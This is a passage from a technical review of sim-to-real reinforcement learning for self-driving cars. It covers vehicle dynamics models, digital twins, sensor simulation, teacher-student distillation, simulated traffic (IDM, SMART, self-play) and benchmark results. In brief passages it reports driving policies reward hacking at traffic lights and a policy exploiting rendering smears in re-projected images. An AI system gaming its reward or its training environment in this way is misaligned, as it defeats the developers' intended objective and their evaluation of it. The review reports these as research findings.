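1. An expert drove the car for 36 minutes on several tracks, with as wide a range of tyre slip as possible, while a motion-capture system tracked it. The team recorded all data 100 times a second.
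2. A program started the model from a recorded state and gave it the recorded commands for 85 samples, or 0.85 s.
3. It computed the mean squared difference between the simulated and the recorded motion.
4. It changed the parameters by gradient descent to reduce that difference, and repeated the process.

The program compared stretches of driving because an error too small to notice in one step adds up over 85 steps. The model included tyre slip and a slow steering motor, with dδ/dt = (δ_target − δ)/T. After a sudden change in the target steering angle, the wheels turn 63 percent of the way to it in T seconds. The team then trained a policy with PPO while randomly varying the fitted parameters, and ran it on the real car. On a 17 m track, the policy's fastest lap was 0.286 s quicker than the expert's and 0.078 s quicker than the fastest lap of a controller that plans by repeated optimisation.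 Motion capture gave the policy a nearly perfect position, so the result concerns dynamics, not perception.

A full-size car can need a more complex model. Werner and colleagues tried the same formula for steering, but added a term for the inertia of the steering rack because the real wheels overshot their target. Engine torque rose slowly at first, faster in the middle of its range and slowly again near the top. No single time constant fits that pattern, so the team made the maximum rate of change depend on the current torque.

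The alternative to such formulas is a learned model. In *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny neural network to reproduce their car's response and used it in the simulator. Their policy later drove in an obstacle-free urban area of Parma. Steinecker and colleagues (2025) object that such networks fit one vehicle, are hard to validate and are sensitive to changes in load, tyres and road surface. Formulas with fitted parameters have much the same weakness, since a fit made on dry asphalt with new tyres describes only those conditions. At a minimum, a developer should test any fitted model on drives that were not used to fit it.

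### Digital twins

A digital twin is a detailed simulation of one particular vehicle, which engineers update with measurements from it. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, compared a twin with the bicycle model. They trained steering policies to follow a path and ran them on an electric test car in a car park. Two of the three policies also practised on paths recorded with the real car. The average distances from the path were:

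| Vehicle model and paths in training | Error in simulation | Error on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model, with recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Digital twin, virtual paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Digital twin, with recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |

The twin helped only when the policy had also practised on recorded paths. Without them, it did no better than the bicycle model, so the results support a narrower claim than the team's conclusion that a detailed model is necessary to minimise the reality gap. The tests covered only four real paths, and on one of them the best policy overall had the largest error of the three. Simulated tests on the twin were also a poor guide to real performance, since the bicycle-model policy did best in them but fell behind on the real car.

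More detail also slows training. On a laptop, 100,000 training steps took 11.7 hours with Voogd and colleagues' twin and 42 minutes with the bicycle model. The MILER policy trained for a billion steps, which took 68 hours on one data-centre GPU with a bicycle model. At the twin's laptop speed, those steps would have taken 13 years.

### Leaving the steering to a conventional controller

A developer can also avoid much of the modelling by changing what the policy outputs. Huang and colleagues' policy outputs a desired curvature κ and speed. A conventional controller on the vehicle converts the curvature into a steering angle by inverting the bicycle formula, δ = arctan(Lκ), where L is the wheelbase. It sets throttle and brake with a PID loop, which responds to the current speed error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A new vehicle then needs only five numbers: the wheelbase, the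 maximum steering angle and the three PID gains. Finding the gains for the van took about ten minutes of tests.

In CARLA, with perfect observations, the success rate fell from 57 to 37 percent when a policy using this interface replaced the original one. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lag in the speed loop and the conversion of sharp curvatures into steering. Even with this interface, a policy can learn turns in CARLA that the van cannot make, because by the bicycle formula CARLA's car can reach a curvature of 0.96 per metre and the van only 0.22. For MILER, Steinecker and colleagues avoided this problem by training within limits that both of their vehicles could meet.

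Their 2025 method goes further and has the real car follow a simulated one. The software places a virtual car at the real car's position, and the policy drives the virtual car under the bicycle model. A conventional steering controller keeps the real car on the virtual car's path. The real car's acceleration is

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 · (position error) + 1.0 · (speed error),

where both errors are measured against the virtual car's state one step earlier. The real car therefore follows about 0.1 s behind. If it falls too far back, the virtual car waits for a step, and if it gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

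On a 1.9 km paved circuit, at up to 40 km/h, the real car deviated from the virtual path by 2.9 cm on average and by at most 18.5 cm, just after the start. Steinecker and colleagues expect the method to fail during drifting, where the bicycle model no longer describes the car. A policy for racing or emergency manoeuvres needs a tyre model, but for ordinary driving a good tracking controller is probably less work.

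### What simulated sensors leave out

Once two vehicles track commands well, perception can cause much of the remaining difference in how they drive. The MILER group ran the same policy on vehicles of 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes around an obstacle-free paved track. When each vehicle built its own bird's-eye view from cameras and lidar, their paths differed by 12.4 cm on average and their speeds by 0.32 m/s. When both received identical views from a prepared map, the differences fell to 7.8 cm and 0.15 m/s.

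Camera images are particularly hard to simulate. At a tunnel exit, a real camera takes a moment to adjust its exposure, and low sun can wash out lane markings. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simpler renderers also omit lens flare and rolling shutter, the distortion of moving objects caused by reading an image row by row. CARLA simulates lidar by tracing rays to the nearest surface, which poorly captures how reflections depend on material and angle. A dark or slanted surface may return too little light for a real lidar to detect, leaving a hole in the scan where the simulated lidar would show a car.

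Many simulators add random noise to sensor readings, but they draw it independently for each frame. If the measured lane position is typically off by 20 cm, averaging 20 such frames reduces the error to about 4.5 cm. Real errors often persist from frame to frame, for example through a whole bend with worn markings, and averaging does not reduce them.

Real sensors also have blind areas. A van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car, but a simulator's list of road users still includes the pedestrian. Huang and colleagues' camera view spans 20 m, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 s.

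A policy can learn to drive within the limits of the real vehicle and sensors if the simulator has the same limits. MILER's bird's-eye view extended less than 30 m ahead, both in training and on the road. With the gentle braking its designers allowed, the vehicle needed 28.4 m to stop from 35 km/h. In training, the policy's top speed stayed limited even when the requested speed exceeded 40 km/h, and Steinecker and colleagues think the short view was the reason.

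### Three kinds of input

Developers can give the policy raw images, a list of objects or an intermediate map. The map can be a bird's-eye view or a semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on.

| Input | What it hides from the policy | Errors it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Nothing the camera records | Differences in light, colour, texture and lens |
| Segmentation or bird's-eye view | Light, colour and texture | Wrong labels, misplaced objects, missing areas |
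| Object list | Everything outside the listed types, such as debris | Missed or phantom objects, wrong positions and speeds |

A policy that receives raw images can use details such as brake lights, but it can also come to rely on the simulator's textures. An object list is easy to simulate, but if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the policy gets no information about them. A bird's-eye view can still show part of an object that the software failed to identify, and it also makes the simulator much simpler. MILER's training maps, for example, were generated from random noise patterns and contained only drivable, semi-drivable and non-drivable cells, with no images.

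The errors then come from the software that builds the map on the real car. Huang and colleagues label the pixels of a camera image and project them onto the ground, assuming it is flat. With their camera 1.7 m above the road, if braking tips the nose down by one degree, a point 20 m ahead appears in the map at 25 m, while a point 5 m ahead moves by only 30 cm. Braking therefore makes the gap to an object ahead look longer than it is, especially when the object is far away.

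Huang and colleagues compared 200 maps built this way in CARLA with the simulator's exact ones. The camera-based maps marked 51 percent of the area as road, compared with 31 percent in the exact maps. The areas they marked as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights overlapped the true ones by less than 1 percent. In 30 simulated drives with the camera-based maps, their main policy ran a red light 13 times and collided 9 times.

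On the road, weather can have a similar effect. MILER's heavier vehicle drove through a narrow gap on its second lap. On the third lap, in rain and fading light, the perception software marked the gap as too narrow, and the vehicle stopped.

### Privileged information and distillation

Training on privileged information does not teach a policy to be cautious about what it cannot observe, such as by slowing down beside a parked van, because an empty area of the map always means an empty road in training. The policy can also learn to react to very small changes, because in the simulator they are always real. If noisy perception makes a car's measured position jump by 30 cm between two frames 0.05 s apart, the car seems to be moving at 6 m/s, and the policy may brake unnecessarily.

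Huang and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA by giving the camera-based maps to a policy trained on exact ones. The success rate fell from 57 to 20 percent, and the average distance driven fell from 187 to 84 m. Further training on the camera-based maps, combined with the curvature-and-speed interface, raised the success rate to 27 percent, a gain of less than one of the ten test routes. The team had first tried changing the observations and outputs at the same time, but training was unstable.

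Teacher-student distillation separates learning to drive from learning to perceive. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy on privileged information, which is fast because the input is small and exact.
2. A student policy drives in the same simulator but receives only simulated sensor data.
3. At every step the program compares the two policies' outputs and adjusts the student to match the teacher.

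As in DAgger, the student drives in step 2 so that it learns the teacher's actions in situations that its own mistakes lead to. Some versions train the student to match the teacher's internal representations instead of its actions.

*Sim2Real*, a Stanford course project by Liu, Catullo and colleagues, used such a version in CARLA. On a four-lane road, the student succeeded in 92 percent of drives, compared with 25 percent for a network trained on sensor data without a teacher. On a simple left turn, the figures were 100 and 32 percent. The student also started from the teacher's weights, so some of the gain may come from those weights rather than from the matching. Liu and colleagues did not test the student on a real vehicle, and distillation in a simulator does not change the difference between simulated and real images.

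Distillation also cannot pass on reactions to things that the student's sensors miss. Suppose one parked van in 20 hides a pedestrian, and the teacher, which receives the pedestrian's position, brakes at 6 m/s² for that van and ignores the rest. The vans all look the same to the student, so it minimises its average squared error by braking at 0.3 m/s² for every one. This is too weak to protect the pedestrian and unnecessary when there isn't one. The sensible behaviour is to pass every van slowly, but the teacher never demonstrates it.

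One remedy is to remove hidden objects from the teacher's input. Another is to train the student with reinforcement learning as well, so that it learns from the collisions directly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method without a teacher, in which the value network gets privileged information and the policy gets only sensor data. This is simple to do in PPO, which uses the value network only during training.

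### Image translation

Image translation was an earlier attempt to let policies use raw images. Voogd and colleagues cite *Virtual to real reinforcement learning for autonomous driving* (Pan and colleagues, 2017) as an example, which uses a generative adversarial network to make synthetic images realistic. In such a system, a generator network alters simulated images and is trained against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. The policy then trains on the altered images. Translation can also turn real camera images into simulator-like ones while the car drives, but this adds computing time to every step.

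Image translation can produce a realistic image with the wrong content. The discriminator scores how real an image looks, so the generator may erase a distant pedestrian without penalty, even though the simulator still records a collision if the car hits that pedestrian. Huang and colleagues add that translation needs a lot of real data and must be retrained for each vehicle. Neural rendering now produces realistic images more directly, by reconstructing scenes from recorded drives.

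### Evidence from small vehicles

Small vehicles make it affordable to test each of these choices on real hardware. In the 2025/26 thesis *From Simulation to Real-World Driving*, Esmaeili Nasab Lahijan trained camera-based policies for a miniature robot and removed components of the training set-up to find which mattered. The choices that made learning fastest in an ideal simulation consistently failed on the robot. The robot completed every lap when training included the four components that proved essential: limits on steering, handling of delays, practice in recovering from mistakes, and noise that increased as the policy improved.

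The result agrees with evidence from full-size vehicles on delay and steering limits, but the robot steered by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, warn that educational robots that steer this way do not accurately reproduce the dynamics of real cars. Such a robot can turn on the spot, so the bicycle formula does not limit its turns. Czechmanowski and colleagues' race car is a better test of vehicle models because it steers with its front wheels and slides like a real car.

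## Simulating other road users

A car responds to its steering and brakes according to physics, so engineers can record the response and fit a model to it. Other road users are harder to simulate because they react to the ego vehicle. A driver may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. People also negotiate by edging forward or waving, and they sometimes break the rules. Recordings are less helpful here because each situation has only one recorded outcome. A recording of a merge doesn't show what the driver behind would have done if the ego vehicle had merged a second earlier.

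Whether a policy learns to merge closely ahead of a faster car depends on how the simulator drives that car. Suppose the ego vehicle merges 10 m ahead of a car closing at 5 m/s, then holds its speed. To avoid a collision, the car behind must decelerate by at least 5²/(2d) m/s², where d is the gap in metres when it starts braking. A driver model that brakes at once has the full 10 m and needs 1.25 m/s², which is gentle. A human who reacts after 1.5 s has 2.5 m left and needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking, and one who reacts after 2 s hits the ego vehicle.

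### Scripts and log replay

In the simplest option, scripted movement, the designer fixes each road user's path and the event that sets it moving. Scripts are useful for dangerous events that recordings rarely contain, but a policy can memorize the script instead of learning to respond to the hazard. If a pedestrian always steps out from behind the same van when the ego vehicle is 20 m away, the policy may learn to brake only at that spot.

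*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a simulator in which cars ahead sometimes brake suddenly, at random times that make the braking harder to predict. Each car in a corridor ahead of the ego vehicle has a 3 percent chance of becoming a candidate. The simulator runs five steps a second, and a candidate has a 5 percent chance of braking at each step, so it brakes after about four seconds on average. It then slows at up to 10 m/s² until it stops.

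Log replay moves every other road user along its recorded path at the recorded times, whatever the ego vehicle does. It is the "non-reactive" mode of nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan scores each 15-second drive from 0 to 100 on progress, safety margins and comfort, and gives a zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

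Replayed traffic is realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays close to where the recorded car was. But in the merging example, the car behind never brakes and hits the ego vehicle after two seconds. If the reward function penalises this collision, the policy learns to avoid merges that a human driver would make room for, because the replayed cars never do. It may also copy the recorded car's pace to avoid being hit from behind. If the designer ignores rear-end collisions because the ego vehicle did not cause them, the policy learns that cutting in carries no penalty.

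Road users who enter a recording late can appear on top of an ego vehicle that has left its recorded path. Xiaomi's simulator therefore adds them only if the ego vehicle is within 5 m and 20 degrees of its recorded position and heading, and if they would not hit anyone.

Habits from replayed traffic can persist. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners trained by imitation scored between 85 and 90 on nuPlan with replayed traffic, as in their training, but had difficulty adapting when the other cars reacted. (A planner is any program that chooses the ego vehicle's path, whether it uses learned policies or fixed rules.)

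### The Intelligent Driver Model

Rule-based agents react to the ego vehicle by formula. The most common formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed and δ a constant, usually 4. The desired gap s* has the standard form

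s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)),

where s₀ is the minimum gap, T the time the driver wants to keep to the car ahead, Δv the closing speed and b a comfortable deceleration. On an empty road the last term of the acceleration formula vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When another car is ahead, the term grows as the gap shrinks and eventually makes the car brake.

The formula does not include a reaction time. In the merging example, the simulated driver starts braking as soon as the ego vehicle is in its lane, so it always slows down in time to avoid a collision. The ego vehicle's ride also stays smooth, so the policy learns to merge this way. On a real road, the same merge makes a human driver brake at 5 m/s² or causes a crash.

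The braking can also be unrealistically strong. Suppose the car behind is travelling at its desired speed of 15 m/s, with s₀ = 1 m and T = 1.5 s as in Xiaomi's simulator, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². Its desired gap is 50 m. If the actual gap is 10 m, the formula gives a deceleration of 25 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) notes that rule-based agents often accelerate in physically impossible ways or deadlock.

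The simulated driver does not react to a merging car until it enters the lane, because the formula includes only the car ahead in the same lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that such drivers ignore attempts to change lanes and that planners can exploit this passivity. A policy trained among them cannot learn that edging over may lead a real driver to open a gap or close it.

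nuPlan uses IDM only for vehicles. Its developers left pedestrians and cyclists on log replay because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A replayed pedestrian never hesitates at the kerb because a car is approaching, so the policy gets no practice in the exchange that decides who goes first.

### Agents learned from recordings

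Learned traffic agents are neural networks trained to continue recorded traffic. SMART, a widely used example, works much like a language model. It represents movement as a sequence of half-second pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts each road user's next piece from the recent movements of all road users. A simulated driver can therefore react to a car in the next lane.

Hagedorn and colleagues tested how this changes benchmark results. They trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios, used it in place of IDM to drive the other vehicles, and ran 13 published planners with both kinds of traffic. The test sets were Val14, with 1,090 scenarios, and Test14-hard, with 280 scenarios on which a strong rule-based planner had scored badly. Six of the planners scored as follows:

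| Planner | Method | Val14, IDM traffic | Val14, SMART traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |

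Nearly all scores were lower with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. On Val14, pure imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard set, imitation planners lost 2.8 points and rule-based planners lost 4.5. The ranking changed much less than the scores did, and the few planners that swapped places had scored similarly with IDM traffic. CaRL tied for first place on Val14 with IDM traffic and led by one point with SMART traffic. These results suggest that IDM traffic mainly overstates how well planners perform and only occasionally ranks them wrongly.

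Dense traffic changed the planners' ranking far more. In crowded lane-change scenarios, CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29 and PlanTF's from 74 to 42, while the simple IDM planner's fell only from 63 to 53, moving it from fourth place to first. CaRL had trained among IDM drivers, and Hagedorn and colleagues interpret its drop as a sign that it depends on them. But this test had only ten scenarios, and in medium-density traffic CaRL's score rose from 38 to 49.

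SMART's traffic is clearly closer to recorded traffic than IDM's. Over eight seconds, its cars were on average 0.75 m from where the real ones had been, compared with 9.6 m for IDM's. But more realistic traffic may not always lower scores. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used a different learned model, based on diffusion (turning random noise into movements step by step). With its traffic, Diffusion Planner's score on the hard set rose from 69 to 76, while PDM-Closed's fell from 75 to 67. Hagedorn and colleagues had found a five-point drop for Diffusion Planner. A planner's rank can therefore depend on which learned model drives the other cars. One possible reason for Diffusion Planner's different results is that it and the *nuPlan-R* traffic are both diffusion models and behave in similar ways.

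The main weakness of learned agents is that they reproduce rare behaviour poorly. Suppose 95 percent of recorded drivers brake for a merging car and 5 percent do not. Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART repeatable by always choosing the most probable movement, so every simulated driver would brake, and a policy trained in such traffic would learn to rely on that. If the program instead draws movements at random in proportion to their probability, the policy meets drivers who do not brake, but only about as often as the network has learned to produce them. Recordings also contain few near-collisions, so the network has few examples of the situations that matter most for safety.

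### The Sim Agents benchmark

Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark measures the realism of simulated traffic directly. An entrant's model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The model must simulate every car, pedestrian and cyclist, including the self-driving car that made the recording. The part that controls the self-driving car must be separate from the rest, so a developer could in principle replace it with a new policy.

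The scoring program turns the 32 versions into a probability distribution for each traffic feature, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or distance to the road edge. It then computes how probable the recorded outcome is under each distribution and combines the results in a weighted average. The 2025 version of the metric added red-light violations. Even a perfect simulator would score below 100 percent, because real behaviour varies. If drivers turn left or right equally often at a junction, the best possible model gives the recorded choice a probability of one half.

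According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal competition in 2026, although the leaderboard still accepts entries. In early 2026, Wizwand's unofficial tracker, *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, ranked SMART-R1, a version of SMART, first with 78.58 percent. All 14 entries listed were within 1.6 points of one another.

Such close scores give little help in choosing which model to train a driving policy against, because the metric hardly penalises a model for omitting rare manoeuvres, including those that may cause a crash. A manoeuvre that one driver in 1,000 makes has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in 32 samples from a model that reproduces it at the correct rate. A model that never produces it scores worse only on the one recording in 1,000 that contains it.

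### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy drive all or most of the vehicles. They drive almost at random at first and become more skilful as the policy improves. Self-play requires no recordings of human driving, and the copies get into many situations that human drivers rarely do.

The best-known result is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their policy trained over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. According to Apple, the simulator produced 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight GPUs. Copies of the policy differed in vehicle type, turning radius and how closely they followed traffic laws, partly because the team randomised the weights in each copy's reward function.

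A single policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, on nuPlan and on recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, although it had trained on none of their data and most of the policies it beat were specialized for one benchmark. The tests covered new maps, vehicle models and traffic, which is more variation than most driving policies face. But all three tests took place in simulators. The Waymo test replayed recordings of human drivers, and IDM controlled nuPlan's reactive traffic.

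In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later used a similar method on a detailed map of a real city where they hope to deploy the policy. Their policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's on the CARLA and Waymo-based benchmarks. The causes included reward hacking at traffic lights and a reward function that gave no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play can produce skilful avoidance without examples, but the copies do not learn traffic rules that bring them no benefit.

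*TerraZero* (2026) extends self-play to pedestrians and cyclists, which most other simulators replay from recordings. Pedestrians trained this way can wait for a car or change course, but they may not do so as people would.

### Conventions that humans do not share

Copies of a policy may converge on habits that no human has. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. The agents may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because every other car behaves as they do. In the merging example, a gap of 10 m can become normal because the car behind is a copy that reacts within one simulation step and has met thousands of such merges.

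Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried to prevent this with a small amount of human data. They first trained a reference policy by imitation on 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a self-play policy with PPO and added a penalty for differing from the reference. The training program minimised

(1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D(τ‖π), where D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · log( τ(a)/π(a) ).

L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ(a) is the probability that the reference gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to it. The sum runs over all 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. D is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and large when the new policy almost never takes an action that the reference takes often. The weight λ was only 0.06, so reaching the destination was still the main goal.

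The team tested the policies in 10,000 unseen scenes, once with copies in the other cars and once with replayed human drivers. It also trained versions among replayed drivers instead of copies. The collision rates were:

| Training | Tested among copies | Tested among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Log replay | 13.2% | 19.5% |
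| Log replay with human penalty | 10.3% | 11.4% |

The policy trained by plain self-play collided three times as often when replayed human drivers replaced the copies of itself. Adding the penalty cut that higher rate nearly in half. Replayed drivers never brake for the ego vehicle, so some of these collisions would not happen with real drivers. A policy trained among replayed humans collided least often when driving among them, but it reached its goal in only 73 percent of drives, compared with 76 percent for self-play with the penalty.

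*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 20 billion training steps instead of about 140 million. It also separated the collisions that the ego vehicle caused from the rest. Among replayed human drivers, policies trained by plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes, and those trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data did so in 0.7 percent. Adding more human data hardly changed this rate. With three hours of human data, the remaining collisions were also milder. Two percent of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 23 percent for plain self-play.

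With 30 minutes of human data, the policy's overall success rate stayed at about 97 percent because the policy left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of drives. *SPACeR* (2025) takes human behaviour from a different source, a large learned traffic model, and uses it to reward the self-play policy for driving like a person.

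### Self-play against learned agents

Supporters of self-play can point to its variety, and supporters of learned agents to their resemblance to people. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, provide the most direct comparison. They selected 1,000 crowded scenarios from Waymo's recordings and tested each planner with several kinds of traffic. A drive scored zero if the ego vehicle caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. The average scores out of 100 were:

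| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| IDM (rules) | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |

The self-play policy scored highest among copies of itself and lost a third of its score among replayed humans. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. But the two rule-based planners, which had no training partners, lost 29 and 41 percent, so much of the drop probably occurs because replayed traffic is harder to drive in. SMART is the only planner in the table whose own best score came among replayed humans, which fits its training on human recordings. The self-play policy still scored slightly higher than SMART there.

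Cornelisse and colleagues' results also favour self-play for training the policy itself. SMART trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes where the other road users replayed recorded human behaviour, more than twice the rate of a policy trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data. When SMART drove every vehicle, 6.1 percent collided. SMART still had the higher realism score (0.755 against 0.725), so an agent can resemble human traffic on average without being safe.

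A reasonable approach is to train the policy with self-play and a little human data, then test it among learned agents that were absent from its training. Scripted road users can add rare behaviour that self-play and human data both leave out. This is a judgement based on simulator-to-simulator comparisons, none of which involved a real vehicle or a live human driver. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to the road an open question.

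### Mixed traffic in DriveZero

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* system combines several kinds of traffic in one simulator. Its driving policy, DriveRL, started from random weights and trained with PPO on 922,703 scenes from nuPlan. In half of the simulated worlds the other vehicles followed their recordings, and in the other half most of them followed IDM. A few braked suddenly, as described earlier, and pedestrians always followed their recordings. Training ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 GPUs, took 21 hours and covered up to about 330 years of driving.

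DriveRL scored 95.2 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with IDM traffic, ahead of the published results for CaRL and GIGAFLOW. It scored 90.0 and 89.2 on the hard set. But DriveRL also trained with replayed and IDM traffic, so these scores do not measure how well it handles unfamiliar drivers.

The simulator can also let the policy drive up to ten of the other vehicles. The best self-play version averaged 93.1 over six nuPlan tests, against 93.0 without self-play, and the other three versions scored slightly lower. Xiaomi's engineers attribute the lack of improvement to the benchmark, saying that more natural interaction with its IDM drivers does not raise the score. This is plausible, and Hagedorn and colleagues' criticism of IDM supports it, but the comparison is not evidence that self-play would help with real drivers.

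DriveRL receives exact object positions, so Xiaomi also used it as the teacher of a camera-based policy. The teacher produced a path for each recorded scene, and the student learned to predict that path from the images. Replacing the human paths with the teacher's slightly lowered the student's score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan recordings, from 93.9 to 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 when the teacher also drove to destinations that the human had not chosen, which produced paths that recordings cannot supply.

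Xiaomi trained DriveRL for its real cars on the company's own recordings, with self-play, and ran it on a small fleet. The cars used DriveRL rather than the camera-based student, and detection and mapping software supplied its inputs. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city road. The paper reports no intervention or collision rate and doesn't compare the policy with one trained without self-play, so the demonstration shows that such a policy can drive among real people, but not how much the simulated traffic contributed.

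## Building the simulator from recorded driving

DriveRL could learn in a simulator without images because it takes object positions as input. A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that renders them realistically. In a game engine such as CARLA's, artists have to model every street. A recorded drive already contains the worn markings, parked vans and low sun of a real street, so many developers now build simulators from recordings. These simulators have to show the street from wherever the policy steers the car.

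Building the simulator from recorded driving narrows the gap in appearance but not the other gaps. The ego vehicle usually still follows a simple motion model, and the traffic often still replays the recording. Recordings also introduce a new problem, because the simulated images are less accurate away from the recording car's path, and a policy in training often leaves that path.

### Re-projecting recorded images

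Re-projection moves the pixels of a recorded frame to imitate a slightly different camera position:

1. A program estimates the distance to the surface behind every pixel.
2. It turns each pixel into a coloured point in space.
3. When the policy steers off the recorded path, the program computes where each point would appear from the new position.
4. It fills the holes, such as a patch of road that a parked car used to hide, from other frames or by guessing.

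For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a sideways move of Δx shifts an object at distance Z by fΔx/Z pixels. If f is 1,000, a move of 1 m shifts a car 10 m away by 100 pixels. If the program wrongly puts that car at 12 m, it shifts the car by only 83 pixels, an error of 17 pixels. After a move of 2 m, the error is 33 pixels.

VISTA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a well-known early simulator that builds new viewpoints from recordings. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described a version that simulates colour cameras, lidar and event cameras (which register changes in brightness). Policies trained in it drove a full-size car without further training, and were more robust than policies trained only on real data. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) used VISTA to train policies for a Lexus SUV from only about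 two hours of driving, or 200,000 images. A conventional controller computed the right commands for the simulated positions, including those the human driver never reached.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, used re-projection. The company typically kept the simulated car within 4 m of its recorded position, because the visual errors grow with distance. This limit restricts braking more than steering, because a car that brakes at 3 m/s² while the recorded car holds its speed falls 4 m behind in 1.6 seconds. Re-projection also assumes a static scene, so neighbouring drivers never react when the simulated car swerves. At night, it puts reflections and light in the wrong places.

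The policy learned to exploit the visual errors. In training, the right action was to steer back towards a human-like path, and the size of the errors indicated how far the car had moved from the recording. The policy could therefore work out its position from smeared edges instead of lane markings. Real camera images have no such smears, so the policy would lack this cue on the road. To prevent the policy from relying on the smears, Goff and colleagues added noise to the output of the network that processes the images. The noise limited that output to roughly 700 bits of information, about 88 characters of plain text, which left little room for details that matter only in the simulator.

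### Reconstructing a street with Gaussian splatting

3D Gaussian splatting builds one model of the street from all the frames of a recording. The model consists of a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program renders the blobs from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real photograph taken there, and adjusts the blobs by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Many systems give each moving vehicle its own group of blobs so that the simulator can move that vehicle separately.

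To compute the colour C of a pixel, the renderer blends the blobs along the line of sight, from front to back:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …,

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. Many arrangements of blobs give the same sum. A grey blob at the wrong distance can match every photograph taken along the recorded path, then appear as a smudge in mid-air when the policy moves the car 2 m to the side. The far side of a parked car may have no accurate blobs at all, because no camera recorded it. Pedestrians are difficult too, since their limbs move and a rigid group of blobs does not.

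NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, takes about 75 minutes to reconstruct a scene, according to *Instant NuRec* (2026). A newer network takes about 1.5 seconds, with a modest loss of visual quality. For 4,000 scenes, this reduces computing time from 5,000 hours to less than two.

### RAD: reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first use of reinforcement learning to train a camera-based policy in Gaussian-splatting scenes. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They reconstructed each clip, then used 3,968 for training and kept 337 for testing.

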